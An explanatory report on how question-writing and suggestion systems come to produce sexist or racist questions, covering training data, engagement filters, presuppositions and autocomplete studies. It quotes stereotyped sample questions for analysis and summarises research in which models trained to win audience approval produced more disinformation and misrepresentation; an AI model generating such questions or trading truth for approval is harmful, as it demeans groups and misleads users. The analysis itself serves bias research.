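# Offensive questions from question-writing systems: how sexist or racist output arises and what safeguards exist

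## What question-writing systems are and what worries their makers

Question generation is the automatic writing of one or more questions from an input, such as a paragraph of text, a street address, the conversation so far, or one or more photographs. When the input is pictures, researchers call the task visual question generation. One long-standing use is in schools, where teachers need questions to test students on a reading passage. Newer systems write questions to make people reply, click or keep talking. Several researchers who build such systems have warned in their papers that the same technique could produce sexist or racist questions.

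### Exam questions and questions that draw replies

A teacher sets an exam question to check whether a student knows an answer the teacher already knows. *The Future of Learning in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) describes how language models, the programs behind chatbots, write open-ended and multiple-choice questions of this kind, sometimes from an instruction alone and sometimes with a few samples added.

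Questions for testing computer vision have much the same character. For VQA, a widely used collection, paid workers had to write questions about a picture that would stump a smart robot, so they asked about what was visibly there. In *Generating Natural Questions About an Image*, Mostafazadeh, Misra and colleagues (2016) instead ruled out every question that a person could answer just by looking at the picture. Given a picture of horses, they consider "How many horses are in the field?" a bad question, because anyone can count them, and "Who won the race?" a good one. They collected 75,000 questions about 15,000 images this way. Under a photo of a motorcycle accident, people asked whether anyone was hurt, although the motorcyclist wasn't in the frame.

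As that last example shows, a good question in the newer task goes beyond what is visible in the picture. The writer has to guess what happened, who the people are and how they know each other, and guesses about people can rely on stereotypes.

From here on, an engaging question is one that people want to answer, as judged by raters or by actual replies. For *Multi-VQG*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 31,421 questions by asking workers to imagine posting five photos on Twitter with a question that would start a conversation. Many of them open with phrases like "Have you ever" and "Do you think". Other workers then ranked machine-written questions, partly by whether they would want to answer them on social media. Yeh and colleagues admit that paid raters don't reproduce the reactions of real users. More important for this report, a rude question can draw plenty of replies, so people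 wanting to answer a question doesn't show that it is decent.

### Where the questions appear

Photo posts are the obvious use for question-writing systems, and Yeh and colleagues also list companion robots, social media bots and reminiscence therapy. They build on earlier research on generating poll questions for social media posts.

Chakrabarty, Lewis and Muresan (2022) worked with the research arm of The New York Times on *CONSISTENT*, which turns a paragraph of a news article into an open-ended question that the paragraph answers. They suggest using the questions to fill an FAQ page, replace headlines in a panel of recommended articles, or help a search box match a reader's query to the right story. The system in *How Well Do You Know Your Audience?* (Stewart and Mihalcea, 2021) reads a draft post asking for advice and writes the questions that readers are likely to ask, so that the writer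 can add the missing information before posting.

Some assistants also generate questions for their users. In *Location-Aware Visual Question Generation with Lightweight Models*, Suwono, Chen and colleagues (2023) want to keep tired drivers alert with questions about their surroundings, such as why Pittsburgh has so many bridges. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a medication assistant, used by thousands of people a day, that asks about symptoms before recommending an over-the-counter medicine.

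With search and chat suggestions, the system writes the question and the user asks it by tapping on it. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot, instructs its model to write six follow-up questions that pique the user's interest and make them want to keep using the chatbot. An offensive suggestion is awkward for the company because it implies that the user might like to ask it.

### How they are built in 2026

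Early systems filled in templates or applied grammatical rules. By 2016 neural networks could write questions, but with limited vocabulary. The best model from Mostafazadeh and colleagues had a vocabulary of 1,942 words, all from its training questions. Researchers then moved to pre-trained models, which learn from large amounts of general text before anyone adapts them to write questions. Today a general language model usually writes the questions, and the maker's job is to steer it.

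*InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail one such product, the Xiaobu assistant on OPPO phones, which has over 150 million monthly users. When someone opens the assistant, a small general model uses the person's past clicks, location and profile to write five suggestions in under 180 milliseconds. Other software filters and ranks them, and at most three are shown. OPPO updates the model daily on new clicks. In a live test, the new system raised the share of displayed suggestions that users clicked from 0.95% to 1.61%.

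Other systems also use clicks in training. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) uses predicted clicks to tune a language model, and corrects for people's tendency to click on whatever is in a prominent position. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, rewards each suggestion during training with a weighted sum. A checklist of quality rules, applied by another language model, has a weight of 0.6, and the predicted chance of a click has a weight of 0.4. A separate reward goes to the whole list for covering different interests. In a one-week test, the trained system drew 48% more clicks than the same service running on written instructions alone.

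Some developers still want a small model that runs on a phone or in a car, but a large general model has often written the small model's training examples. Suwono and colleagues got their examples from GPT-4. In *Learning to Ask*, Phukan, Gupta and Ekbal (2026) add questions from GPT-4V and Gemini to human-written ones.

These changes have made the questions much better, but they have also removed the crude limit that a small vocabulary placed on offensive output. A network with 1,942 words can produce fewer kinds of offensive questions than a general model, which has learned from a great deal of what people write online, including offensive material.

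### Terms for offence and for screening

In this report, an offensive question is one that demeans, stereotypes or insults people, whether because of their sex (sexist), their race (racist) or something else. It can do this without containing a rude word. For example, asking "Which doctor does she work for?" about a photo of a woman in a hospital corridor assumes that she isn't the doctor.

"Inappropriate" is a broader term that covers any question wrong for its setting. A cheerful question about the catering, posted under photos of a funeral, is inappropriate but not sexist or racist. Suwono and colleagues warn that a question engaging enough to interest a driver may also distract the driver from the road.

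A content classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be offensive. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the hospital question scores 0.3. The system shows the question, which is a false negative because the question is offensive. If "When did women first get the vote in your country?" scores 0.6, the system blocks it, which is a false positive because the question is harmless. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but let more offensive questions through, and lowering it tends to do the reverse.

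Chakrabarty and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with a different score, which measures whether the article answers the question. They discard every question that scores under 0.4, a value they chose after human judges had looked at the results of three nearby settings. When they tried much stricter cut-offs, between 0.6 and 0.9, some paragraphs ended up with no questions.

### What the makers have warned of

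Yeh and colleagues close their paper with three sentences on ethics. They acknowledge that someone could use a similar approach to generate "inappropriate, sexist, or racist questions". They add that the system's questions might inherit biases from the data used to build two ready-made components, one that labels what is happening in a picture and one that handles language. They call for more research to understand and reduce these risks.

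The statement contains two different worries. The first is inherited bias, which is prejudice that a system takes over from its training data or from the models it is built on. Nobody has to intend it, so a well-meaning team can ship it without noticing. The second is repurposing, in which someone who wants offensive output deliberately turns a method built for a harmless aim to a harmful one.

Suwono and colleagues discuss only inherited bias. GPT-4 wrote the questions in their dataset, so any biases it has pass into the dataset and then into the small model they trained on it, which could produce sexist or racist questions. They hope to draw on other people's research into the problem. Their system includes a classifier, but it was designed to separate engaging questions from dull ones, not to detect offensive ones.

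Stewart and Mihalcea warn that their models "could be modified to generate abusive or factually misleading questions", a use they do not endorse. They also mention that text generation in general can reinforce negative stereotypes. Their model receives a post and a label for the social group of an imagined reader, such as expert or novice, American or not, and writes the question that such a reader would ask. Those groups are innocuous enough, but writing in the voice of some other groups would not be.

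Chakrabarty and colleagues worry about biases from the Reddit forum that supplied their training questions and from internet text more broadly. They also mention potential misuse, without spelling it out. They say the controls in their system counter these risks, but that claim seems too generous. The controls tie each question to keywords from the article and discard questions that the article can't answer. That should cut down on invented facts, but a question can stick to the topic, have its answer in the text and still be sexist. Their other proposal addresses the risks more directly. They sketch a tool in which a newsroom employee approves, edits or rejects each question before publication, and they call this human in the loop essential for readers' trust when questions may go straight to readers.

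How useful a safeguard is depends heavily on which of the two problems it is meant to address. A newspaper whose system has picked up a stereotype would like to know, and would be willing to use an editor or a classifier to check the questions. Someone who has repurposed the method on their own computer has no editor and can leave the classifier out.

All four statements are warnings, and none includes a count of offensive questions. Human raters for Yeh and colleagues ranked questions by how natural and engaging they were and how well they fitted the photos. Those for Suwono and colleagues scored engagement, naturalness, coherence, common sense and grounding in the surroundings. Stewart and Mihalcea had raters judge whether questions were answerable, relevant and understandable, and Chakrabarty and colleagues had them judge whether questions were well formed. No raters were asked to judge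 offensiveness, so the ratings don't show how often the systems would produce offensive questions.

Researchers have measured bias in general language models. For *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025) collected 3,600 responses in Italian to prompts that left people's gender open. They focused on gender and professions, and found that the models' text can perpetuate stereotypes. This makes inherited bias in question-writing systems more plausible, since the same sort of model now writes the questions. The study doesn't measure how often generated questions are biased, and it has no bearing on repurposing.

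Not every paper warns about offensive output. The ethics section of Phukan and colleagues covers consent, ethics board approval, data access and fair pay for annotators, but not offensive output. The ethics statement of Liu and colleagues deals only with their use of ChatGPT to polish the manuscript. Their published standard for human reviewers bars pornography, politics, violence and illegal activity, but does not mention sexism or racism. It also marks down suggestions that make unfounded assumptions about the user's identity, which might catch a few stereotyped ones.

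## How an engaging-question generator is built and where offence can enter

Yeh et al. and Suwono et al. describe their systems in enough detail to trace each step from the photograph to the displayed question and see where prejudice could enter. Both systems are now outdated, and a developer in 2026 would probably give the photos to one general model and ask it for a question. But the older systems split that job into separate steps, and researchers have tested several of those steps for bias.

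### Multi-VQG: five photos and a story

The photos in Multi-VQG came from Flickr albums of events such as weddings or a first day at school. For an earlier project, workers had picked five photos taken within 48 hours from each album and written a short story to go with them. Yeh and colleagues paid 878 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write the 31,421 questions for 9,699 of these five-photo sequences.

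Workers first listed the five most important objects or events in the photos, then described the sequence in one or more sentences, and finally wrote the question for the imagined Twitter post. The researchers added the first two steps because they expected people who write a question straight away to ask about the first object they notice. To test this, they tried the three steps on 200 photos from the 2016 collection by Mostafazadeh and colleagues. The new questions averaged 12 words, against 7 for the old ones, and used 608 different words instead of 360.

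The same instruction can also bring workers' assumptions into the questions. A worker who describes a woman in an office as a secretary in the second stage will probably ask about a secretary in the third. The workers were all in the United States, and one of them wrote 1,249 of the questions, about 4% of the total, so a noticeable share of the data reflects one person's habits of thought. Yeh and colleagues corrected the grammar by hand, but they don't report removing any questions for their content. They do point out that crowd workers want their work approved and may write more politely than real Twitter users. That probably kept out crude insults, but it would do much less to keep out polite questions that contain stereotypes.

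They report no audit for stereotypes either, so the nearest evidence comes from similar collections. *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) examines five collections of questions and answers about photos. Questions about men outnumbered questions about women by about two to one. In one collection, the answer "skateboarding" occurs 835 times for men and 60 times for women. The researchers also read more than 300 examples from each collection and found harmful ones in three of the five. One question is why a woman is surfing, with the answer "to burn off calories". Another is what made a girl's skin so dark, as though lighter skin were normal.

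The harmful examples tended to involve questions that the photo couldn't answer. When asked what two women in a picture were talking about, people answered "men", "hair" and "shopping". Of the two collections without such examples, one was generated by software from labels of what was in each photo, and the makers of the other had removed questions that the photo couldn't answer. The makers of a system like Multi-VQG can't use that fix, because they want questions that go beyond the photo.

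The comparison is limited because in many of these examples the stereotype is in the answer, and a question generator produces only the question. Hirota and colleagues also found the examples by reading and do not estimate how common they are.

### Labelling who is doing what

In Multi-VQG, a recognition model first labels each photo with a verb and one to six roles. For a photo of a man teaching a boy, it returns "teaching", with "man" as the teacher and "room" as the place. The text model then receives these words along with a numerical form of the photo, so a wrong label can influence the question even when the photo contradicts the label.

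Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, tested an earlier model on the same kind of task. For each of 212 activities, they calculated men's share of the photos that showed a man or a woman in the active role. For cooking, the share was 33% in the training photos. When the trained model labelled new photos, which the researchers assumed had the same mix, the share was 16%. The model had either labelled some of the men who were cooking as women or not labelled them as cooking. Men's share fell from 40% to 12% for serving and rose from 88% to 100% for tuning.

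Zhao and colleagues call this bias amplification. It happens because the model relies on which labels usually go together when the picture is unclear. Those associations can help it identify a blurry object in a cook's hand as a spatula, but they are a poor basis for guessing the cook's sex. Fewer than half of the activities showed amplification, and the average shift was five percentage points, or seven for activities that were already heavily skewed. These figures don't carry over to the recognition model in Multi-VQG, which is a later one, but that model learned the same sort of labels and could guess in the same way.

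The last component is VL-T5, a model that takes in text and pictures and produces text. Yeh and colleagues trained several versions on their questions, each already trained on other material, and asked workers to rank the generated questions for 100 photo sequences. In a three-way comparison, workers ranked the version already trained on the Flickr stories most engaging 35.8% of the time, and a version already trained on a set of reasoning questions 30.1%. Chance would give 33.3%. Earlier training on stories therefore seems to help, though only modestly.

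The mistakes suggest how the model fills in those stories. For photos that included a baseball game, one version generated a question about whether the reader was fascinated by football. Another generated a question about costume parties because some people were in costume. Confusing two sports is harmless, but the same sort of guess about which adult is the coach and which is somebody's mother can easily follow a stereotype.

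The model also draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, so the same five photos can produce a different question on the next run. A developer can't assume from one harmless result that the next will be harmless too.

### LocaVQG: GPT-4 drafts and a filter

LocaVQG is Suwono and colleagues' name for the task of writing questions for drivers about their surroundings. They began with 3,759 locations in Pittsburgh, Orlando and New York, each with four street-view photos and a map coordinate. In May 2023 the public couldn't yet give GPT-4 pictures, so the researchers used one program to turn each photo into a caption and another to turn the coordinate into a street address. They gave GPT-4 the captions and address, told it to act as a tour guide driving with tourists, and asked for ten engaging questions.

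Captions have the same weakness as activity labels. Hirota and colleagues (2022) describe earlier research in which captioning models wrote "man" for a photo with a laptop even when the only person pictured was a woman. GPT-4 could not detect such a mistake because it was never given the photo.

The address is a less obvious source of trouble. GPT-4 used it to recall landmarks and local history, such as the wartime allies after whom Pittsburgh's Boulevard of the Allies is named. But a language model may well have also learned a neighbourhood's reputation and the race of its residents. Suwono and colleagues didn't test for this. One test would be to keep the captions fixed, swap the addresses, and compare the questions.

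The next step was to train a classifier to separate engaging questions from dull ones. The engaging examples were 31,098 questions from Multi-VQG, and the dull ones were 20,239 questions from SQuAD, a collection for testing reading comprehension. For example, "Why is that man playing billiards by himself?" was labelled engaging and "What document was signed in 1999?" was labelled dull. The classifier was right 99% of the time on new examples, but strictly speaking it learned to tell which collection a question came from. Any sexist question in Multi-VQG was therefore used in training as an example of an engaging question. The billiards question suggests that speculation about strangers also made a question more likely to be classified as engaging.

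Ten questions for each location would make about 37,600, and 35,551 remained after filtering, so the classifier seems to have removed only about 5% of GPT-4's questions. A model of 15.6 million parameters, small enough for a phone, was then trained on the remaining questions. It also learned to imitate a larger model trained on GPT-4's questions, so GPT-4's biases could reach it both directly from the questions and through the larger model.

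In use, the small model drafts a question, the classifier accepts or rejects it, and the model redrafts until one gets through. This took 1.73 extra drafts per question on average, which implies that the classifier accepts a little over 36% of drafts. It is much harder on the small model than it was on GPT-4. (Suwono and colleagues had considered GPT-4 as the judge, but it called all ten of its own questions engaging.)

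To measure the benefit, they had three workers rate each question for 100 locations on a five-point scale. Redrafting raised the average engagement score slightly, from 3.96 to 4.03. The score for how well questions fitted the surroundings rose more, from 3.79 to 4.03.

No rater in either study judged offensiveness, so a version of either system that wrote more sexist questions could have scored better. The samples were also too small to catch rare offensive questions. If one question in a thousand is offensive, a random sample of 100 will contain none about nine times out of ten.

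### Changing only the person in the picture

Current general models take pictures directly, which removes the separate recognition and captioning steps but not the guesses about people. Researchers test for these guesses by changing only the sex or race of the person in a picture and seeing whether the text changes.

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) ran the largest such test, reported in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*. They used 171,000 synthetic pictures in matched sets. Each picture in a set showed someone in the same occupation and setting but with a different combination of race, sex or body type. They collected over 57 million responses to requests such as listing five keywords to describe the person, and used a classifier to score the responses for toxic language from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the lowest score in each set from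 the highest. Where race and sex varied, the average difference for the five open models was between 0.05 and 0.20, depending on the model and the request.

Most of the text was harmless, but Howard and colleagues also found some highly offensive responses. In the sets with the largest differences, pictures of Black men and women accounted for 40 to 50% of the most toxic responses. GPT-4o, the one commercial model, had lower scores, partly because it refused to answer about some groups more often than others. The open models in this test are now old and weak, but the pattern still matters for a service that writes millions of questions, because even a very rare kind of output will reach somebody. Toxicity scores mainly measure harsh language, so a question like "Which doctor does she work for?" would probably score low.

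Because models might respond differently to synthetic pictures than to real ones, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 real photos of people in six occupations for *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They edited each photo into ten versions, covering five races and both sexes, with the same clothes, pose and background. They then showed pairs of versions to models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to pick men when asked who earned more and women when asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. They often judged Black women to be the lower earners, whomever they were compared with.

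In another task, the models recommended a salary for someone with a given occupation and biography, and changing only the face could change the amount. The direction and size of these effects varied a lot between models and occupations, so no single figure describes how biased such a model is. Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers for their edited photos with its answers for ordinary photos, where clothes and backgrounds vary too. The answers differed more between men and women with the ordinary photos. People post ordinary photos, so a test that edits only faces may understate the difference in actual use.

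These models had to choose, whereas a question writer can avoid the subject of income. An experiment with stories comes closer to question writing. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a photo of the supposed user with an unrelated request, such as one for a story about an imaginary person. The characters were more often mechanics when the photo showed a man and more often nurses when it showed a woman. Health workers appeared more often for Black users, and lawyers more often for White users.

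The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100, where 0 means that characters had the same mix of traits whoever the user was. GPT-5 scored 14.5 on sex and 16.8 on race, while the open models scored between 21 and 48 on sex and between 22 and 28 on race. Even a fair model would score slightly above 0, because each group got only 500 stories and some difference would arise by chance. The photos showed different people, matched by group, rather than edited copies, so the comparison is less tightly controlled than the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

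In this study, GPT-5 refused to answer direct questions from older tests about the person in a picture, such as whether she was a secretary or a chief executive, 49% to 97% of the time, depending on the test. It never refused the story requests or the other unrelated tasks, but its stories still varied with the user's sex and race. A request for an engaging question about holiday photos looks just as innocent, so it would probably get past the same safeguard. None of the three studies had models write questions, so this is an inference.

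### Picking the questions people like

Besides bias in the data or a model, an engagement filter can increase the share of offensive questions. This can happen even if the filter contains no prejudice of its own, because offensive drafts may pass it more easily than others.

In a hypothetical system, 1% of drafts are offensive, and the filter accepts 60% of those and 36% of the rest. Out of 10,000 drafts, it would accept 60 of the 100 offensive ones and 3,564 of the other 9,900. Offensive questions would therefore make up 60 of the 3,624 accepted, or about 1.7%.

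The filter has reduced the number of offensive drafts from 100 to 60, but a system like LocaVQG redrafts until something is accepted, so every user still gets a question. About 17 users in 1,000 would see an offensive question with the filter, compared with 10 without it. The filter also raises the base rate, which is the share of offensive questions among those that reach any later screening for offence.

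The result depends on the two acceptance rates. If the filter accepted only 20% of the offensive drafts, their share would fall to about 0.6%. Suwono and colleagues didn't measure either rate, so it is unclear whether their filter raises or lowers the share of offensive questions. Their classifier learned to favour chatty, personal questions over questions about documents and dates, and a stereotyped question about a stranger will usually sound more like the first kind. That is a reason to suspect that the filter raises the share, but it doesn't show that it does.

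Retraining the model on the accepted questions can compound the effect, because it changes what the model drafts in future, whereas a filter only chooses among existing drafts. If the new model reproduces the mix of accepted questions exactly, it starts from 1.7% instead of 1%, and filtering raises the share to 2.7%. Another round raises it to 4.5%. Real training doesn't copy proportions exactly, and a developer may also reward other qualities, as Alibaba does with its checklist of quality rules.

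El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win an audience's approval has harmful side effects. They used two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, which anyone can download, run and alter. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote competing posts about it. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personalities, who chose between the posts, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They did the same for sales pitches and election messages.

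GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in election messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
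| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Training the models to win approval raised nine of the ten rates, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's summary reports the most dramatic increase as 188.6%, which is a change from 1.66% to 4.79%. Most of the other increases were under two percentage points. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell even though the simulated readers liked the posts better after training.

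The readers were simulated too. El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. They did not test the new social media posts this way.

The evidence for question generation is indirect. The models wrote statements, which can get a fact such as a death toll wrong, whereas a question like "Have you ever been to a costume party?" makes no factual claim. None of the checks looked for sexism or racism. The check for populism comes closest, since populism sets one group of people against another, but the target in the published examples is a political camp. A direct test would be to train a question-writing model on its readers' reactions and have people judge its questions for sexism and racism before and after training. OPPO already updates its model on new clicks every day, so it has the data to try this with real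 users.

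## How a question can be sexist or racist without an offensive word

The question about the woman in the hospital corridor, "Which doctor does she work for?", is offensive because of a presupposition, which is what linguists call something a question takes for granted. Anyone who answers the question seems to accept the presupposition.

### What a question takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives a stricter definition. A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. If there had been no president, any name given as an answer would be wrong.

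Many offensive questions follow the pattern "Why are members of group X so Y?", such as "Why are women such nervous drivers?" *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a course page from Eastern Illinois University, explains that a question presupposes whatever all its direct answers presuppose. Every direct answer to the example has the form "Women are nervous drivers because...", so the question presupposes that women are nervous drivers.

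The hostile answer "Because they're timid" and the sympathetic answer "Because other drivers bully them" both imply that women are nervous drivers. Even "I don't know" leaves that claim unchallenged. Some yes-or-no questions work the same way. If someone asks "Have women stopped being nervous drivers?", "yes" means that they used to be and "no" means that they still are.

Anyone who rejects the claim has to reject the question too, by saying "But they aren't". The encyclopedia calls this a corrective answer, and most theorists don't count it as a direct answer. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* describes a test for presuppositions based on such objections. If a sentence presupposes something, a listener who didn't already know it should be able to reply "hey, wait a minute". In practice, listeners often don't object. Von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*,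 describes how a conversation adjusts "quietly and without fuss" to what a speaker takes for granted. If a colleague says she has to collect her sister from the airport, nobody asks for proof that she has a sister. Listeners can accept a claim about half the population in the same way, even though nobody has argued for it.

The "why are they so" pattern is also hard to refute. It doesn't specify how many women are nervous drivers, so one confident driver doesn't disprove it. And "so" or "such" implies a comparison with another group that the question doesn't name. Nic Subtirelu, then a doctoral student in linguistics, noticed this in searches about why Black people have big noses. In a passage quoted in *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (2013), a post from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, Subtirelu points out that such questions treat European noses as the norm.

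### "I was only asking"

The strength of this excuse depends on the form of the question. Someone who asks "Are women worse drivers than men?" hasn't asserted anything, because the question leaves both answers open. Roberts's *Just-asking questions* examines yes-or-no questions of this kind in headlines. Readers expect a news outlet to know the facts, so when it prints a question instead of a statement, they can infer that nobody knows the answer and that the matter is up for debate. A publisher can use this to suggest an outlandish claim and still plausibly deny having made it. One of Roberts's examples, from the website Infowars, is "Is Amazon sabotaging first book about Trump assassination attempt?"

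The excuse of "just asking" is weaker for a why-question. A question usually keeps the presuppositions of the statement it is formed from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?", which leaves open whether the knave did it but still takes for granted that somebody did. Listeners can normally expect a sincere asker to believe what the question presupposes, so someone who asks why women are such nervous drivers has also suggested that they are. The excuse often works anyway, because the asker never stated the claim and the objector has to spell it out before challenging it.

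A question generator makes denial even easier, since its owner can say that no person asked the question. Roberts's point about authority also applies if the question appears on a newspaper's website, where Chakrabarty and colleagues intended their questions to appear. Readers are likely to treat it as the newspaper's own.

### Four kinds of offensive question

Offensive questions fall into roughly four kinds, and a person or program checking them needs different information to recognise each.

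Some offensive questions are insults phrased as questions, such as "How crazy are religious people?" The insulting word usually identifies them, but sometimes only in context. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "scum", which is an insult after a person's name but harmless in a search about pond scum.

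Other questions presuppose a stereotype, like those about the hospital and the nervous drivers. Their words are ordinary, so the checker needs information about the stereotype to catch them. Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft compare two search suggestions, "girls should play softball" and "girls should play baseball". The first can reinforce the idea that baseball is for boys, while the second can challenge it. A program can't detect this difference without information about which sport people associate with boys.

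Some questions single a person out by group, such as the familiar "Where are you really from?" "Really" dismisses the answer the person has given or would give, and the question presupposes that someone who looks like that can't be from here. A system can also single out a group without a word like "really." It might write "Where is your family from?" under photos of Asian families and "What are you celebrating?" under photos of white ones. Both questions are polite, and a checker who sees one at a time will find nothing wrong with either. Hazen and colleagues make the same point about search suggestions, that finding bias may require comparing what the system offers for different groups.

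A question can also be harmless in one setting and offensive in another. "Where did you get the costume?" is fine under a Halloween photo but insulting under a photo of wedding guests in traditional Nigerian dress. Whether a phrase offends can also depend on the country. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "black and tan", a beer cocktail in the United States but a reminder in Ireland of a force notorious for its brutality. They also describe suggestions that are inappropriate because the user did nothing to invite them. For example, someone who has typed only "what does the" may not want a search engine to bring up the Bible's view of abortion.

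These kinds overlap. "Why is the French army so bad?" is an insult and also presupposes that the army is bad. Hazen and colleagues describe each suggestion along several dimensions, including its subject matter, target, wording and possible harm, rather than assigning it to a single category. Under subject matter, they list stereotypes separately from harmful speech such as profanity and threats, and say that earlier research has often overlooked subtle stereotypes. Their other categories, such as pornography and misinformation, go well beyond sexism and racism.

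*When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?* (Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai, 2020) defines problematic suggestions as those that may be "unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory, or biased", or that are deceitful or otherwise harmful. Other researchers have adopted this definition. The paper lists disagreement over what is harmful as one reason such suggestions are hard to find, so even with a careful definition, reasonable people will label some cases differently.

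### What search engines have suggested

Much of the evidence on machine-suggested questions comes from autocomplete, the list of suggested searches that appears as a user types. In an early study, the linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts typed the beginnings of questions, such as "why do black" and "do gay people", into Google and recorded the suggested endings. They sorted the resulting 2,690 questions about 12 social groups by the quality each one mentioned (Baker 2013, *In the press*).

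Questions about Muslims and Jewish people concerned aspects of their appearance or behaviour, and those about white people concerned their sexual attitudes. Black people, gay people and men drew the most negative stereotypes. However, according to the publisher's press release, Cision's *Don't be Evil?*, Baker and Potts also typed in the word "people" for comparison, and it produced the highest proportion of negative questions, mostly about why people do hurtful things.

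A negative question is not necessarily prejudiced. "Why are people so cruel?" does not single out any group, but replacing "people" with the name of an ethnic group makes it prejudiced. A count of negative questions about a group will include both prejudiced questions and ordinary complaints about human beings.

A later study has a similar problem. In November 2023, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues collected the suggestions that Google and Baidu, China's main search engine, gave for "Why are [group] so" with 146 social groups (*A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, 2024). Google offered no suggestions for many groups, including all seven defined by sexual orientation, probably because it suppresses suggestions on such topics. GPT-4 rated the sentiment of the suggestions that kept to the pattern and the group, and more than half were negative in nearly every category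 on both search engines.

Google suggested questions that described Asian parents as "controlling" and millennials as "lonely" and "poor". The question about Asian parents repeats an ethnic stereotype, but the questions about millennials could come from someone who sympathises with them. A sentiment score doesn't separate sympathy from contempt, and it doesn't measure whether a question presupposes a generalisation about a group, as all of these do.

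At the time of the Baker and Potts study, Google drew its suggestions largely from what earlier users had typed, whereas a language model writes new ones. DisinfoLab's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* (2022) compared how Google and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, completed 265 openings of two to five words about gender, sexuality, race or religion. Researchers labelled the 1,645 completions by hand and judged 43.8% of GPT-3's to be negative, compared with 30.2% of Google's. Among completions about women, the figures were 80.6% and 59.7%.

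Much of the gap is probably because Google was moderating its suggestions, while GPT-3's output had only a warning for contentious text. The true gap may be even larger. The researchers left out openings that combined two identities, such as race and sex, because Google mostly refused to complete them, and an unmoderated model might do especially badly on those. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and these percentages don't describe current models, which have had much more training in what not to write. The study is still a useful example of what a model can produce when it has learned from web text and nobody moderates its suggestions.

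Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024), in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, read suggestions more closely instead of scoring them. In July and August 2023 they entered 84 openings for each of four racial groups, from five US states. This gave them 241 different suggestions, some of them questions and some statements. They sorted 217 of these into five areas:

| Area | Suggestions | Examples of what it covers |
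|---|---|---|
| Culture | 104 | Clothing, accents, ethnic humour, relationships |
| Ability | 55 | Music, sport, money, intelligence |
| Social equity | 27 | Racial justice, representation in films |
| Appearance | 16 | Hygiene, skin tone |
| Manner | 15 | Aggression, laziness |

Each area has few suggestions, but some are lopsided. All six suggestions about hygiene concerned Black people, as did all four about money and nine of the ten about skin tone. One of the hygiene suggestions was "how often should a black man wash his hair". Ha and colleagues acknowledge that it may well come from Black users who want advice on caring for textured hair. But YouTube suggested no questions about washing for any other group, and there is an old racist stereotype about Black people and cleanliness. Like the questions about where a family is from, this one looks worse when compared with what other groups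 get.

A suggestion can also be more offensive than the content it leads to. "Black woman can't buy a dress" led to a video that criticises shop staff for treating a Black customer differently from a white one. Anyone who read only the suggestion would miss that criticism. Other suggestions themselves opposed prejudice, such as "is there a hispanic disney princess", which the researchers read as a wish for better representation.

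In all four studies, researchers began by typing in the name of a group. The percentages therefore describe suggestions about those groups, which someone looking for a soup recipe would be unlikely to see. These percentages can't be used as the base rate for a system that writes questions about holiday photos.

### Where two datasets draw the line

To train a classifier on questions, developers need examples that people have already labelled. One large collection, from the question-and-answer website Quora, contains about 1.3 million questions marked as sincere or insincere, of which roughly 6% are insincere. *Detect Toxic Content to Improve Online Conversations* (Mediratta and Oswal, 2019) defines an insincere question as one asked to make a statement rather than to get a helpful answer. Signs of insincerity include an exaggerated tone, an attack on a group, a false or absurd premise, and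 sexual content meant to shock.

Labeling questions as insincere catches many that have offensive presuppositions, but the label depends on what the asker intended. A person can ask a sexist question sincerely, such as why women are such nervous drivers. A question generator has no intentions, so its questions have to be judged by their wording and setting. The label is also too broad for finding sexism and racism, since a question about an absurd conspiracy can be insincere without demeaning any group.

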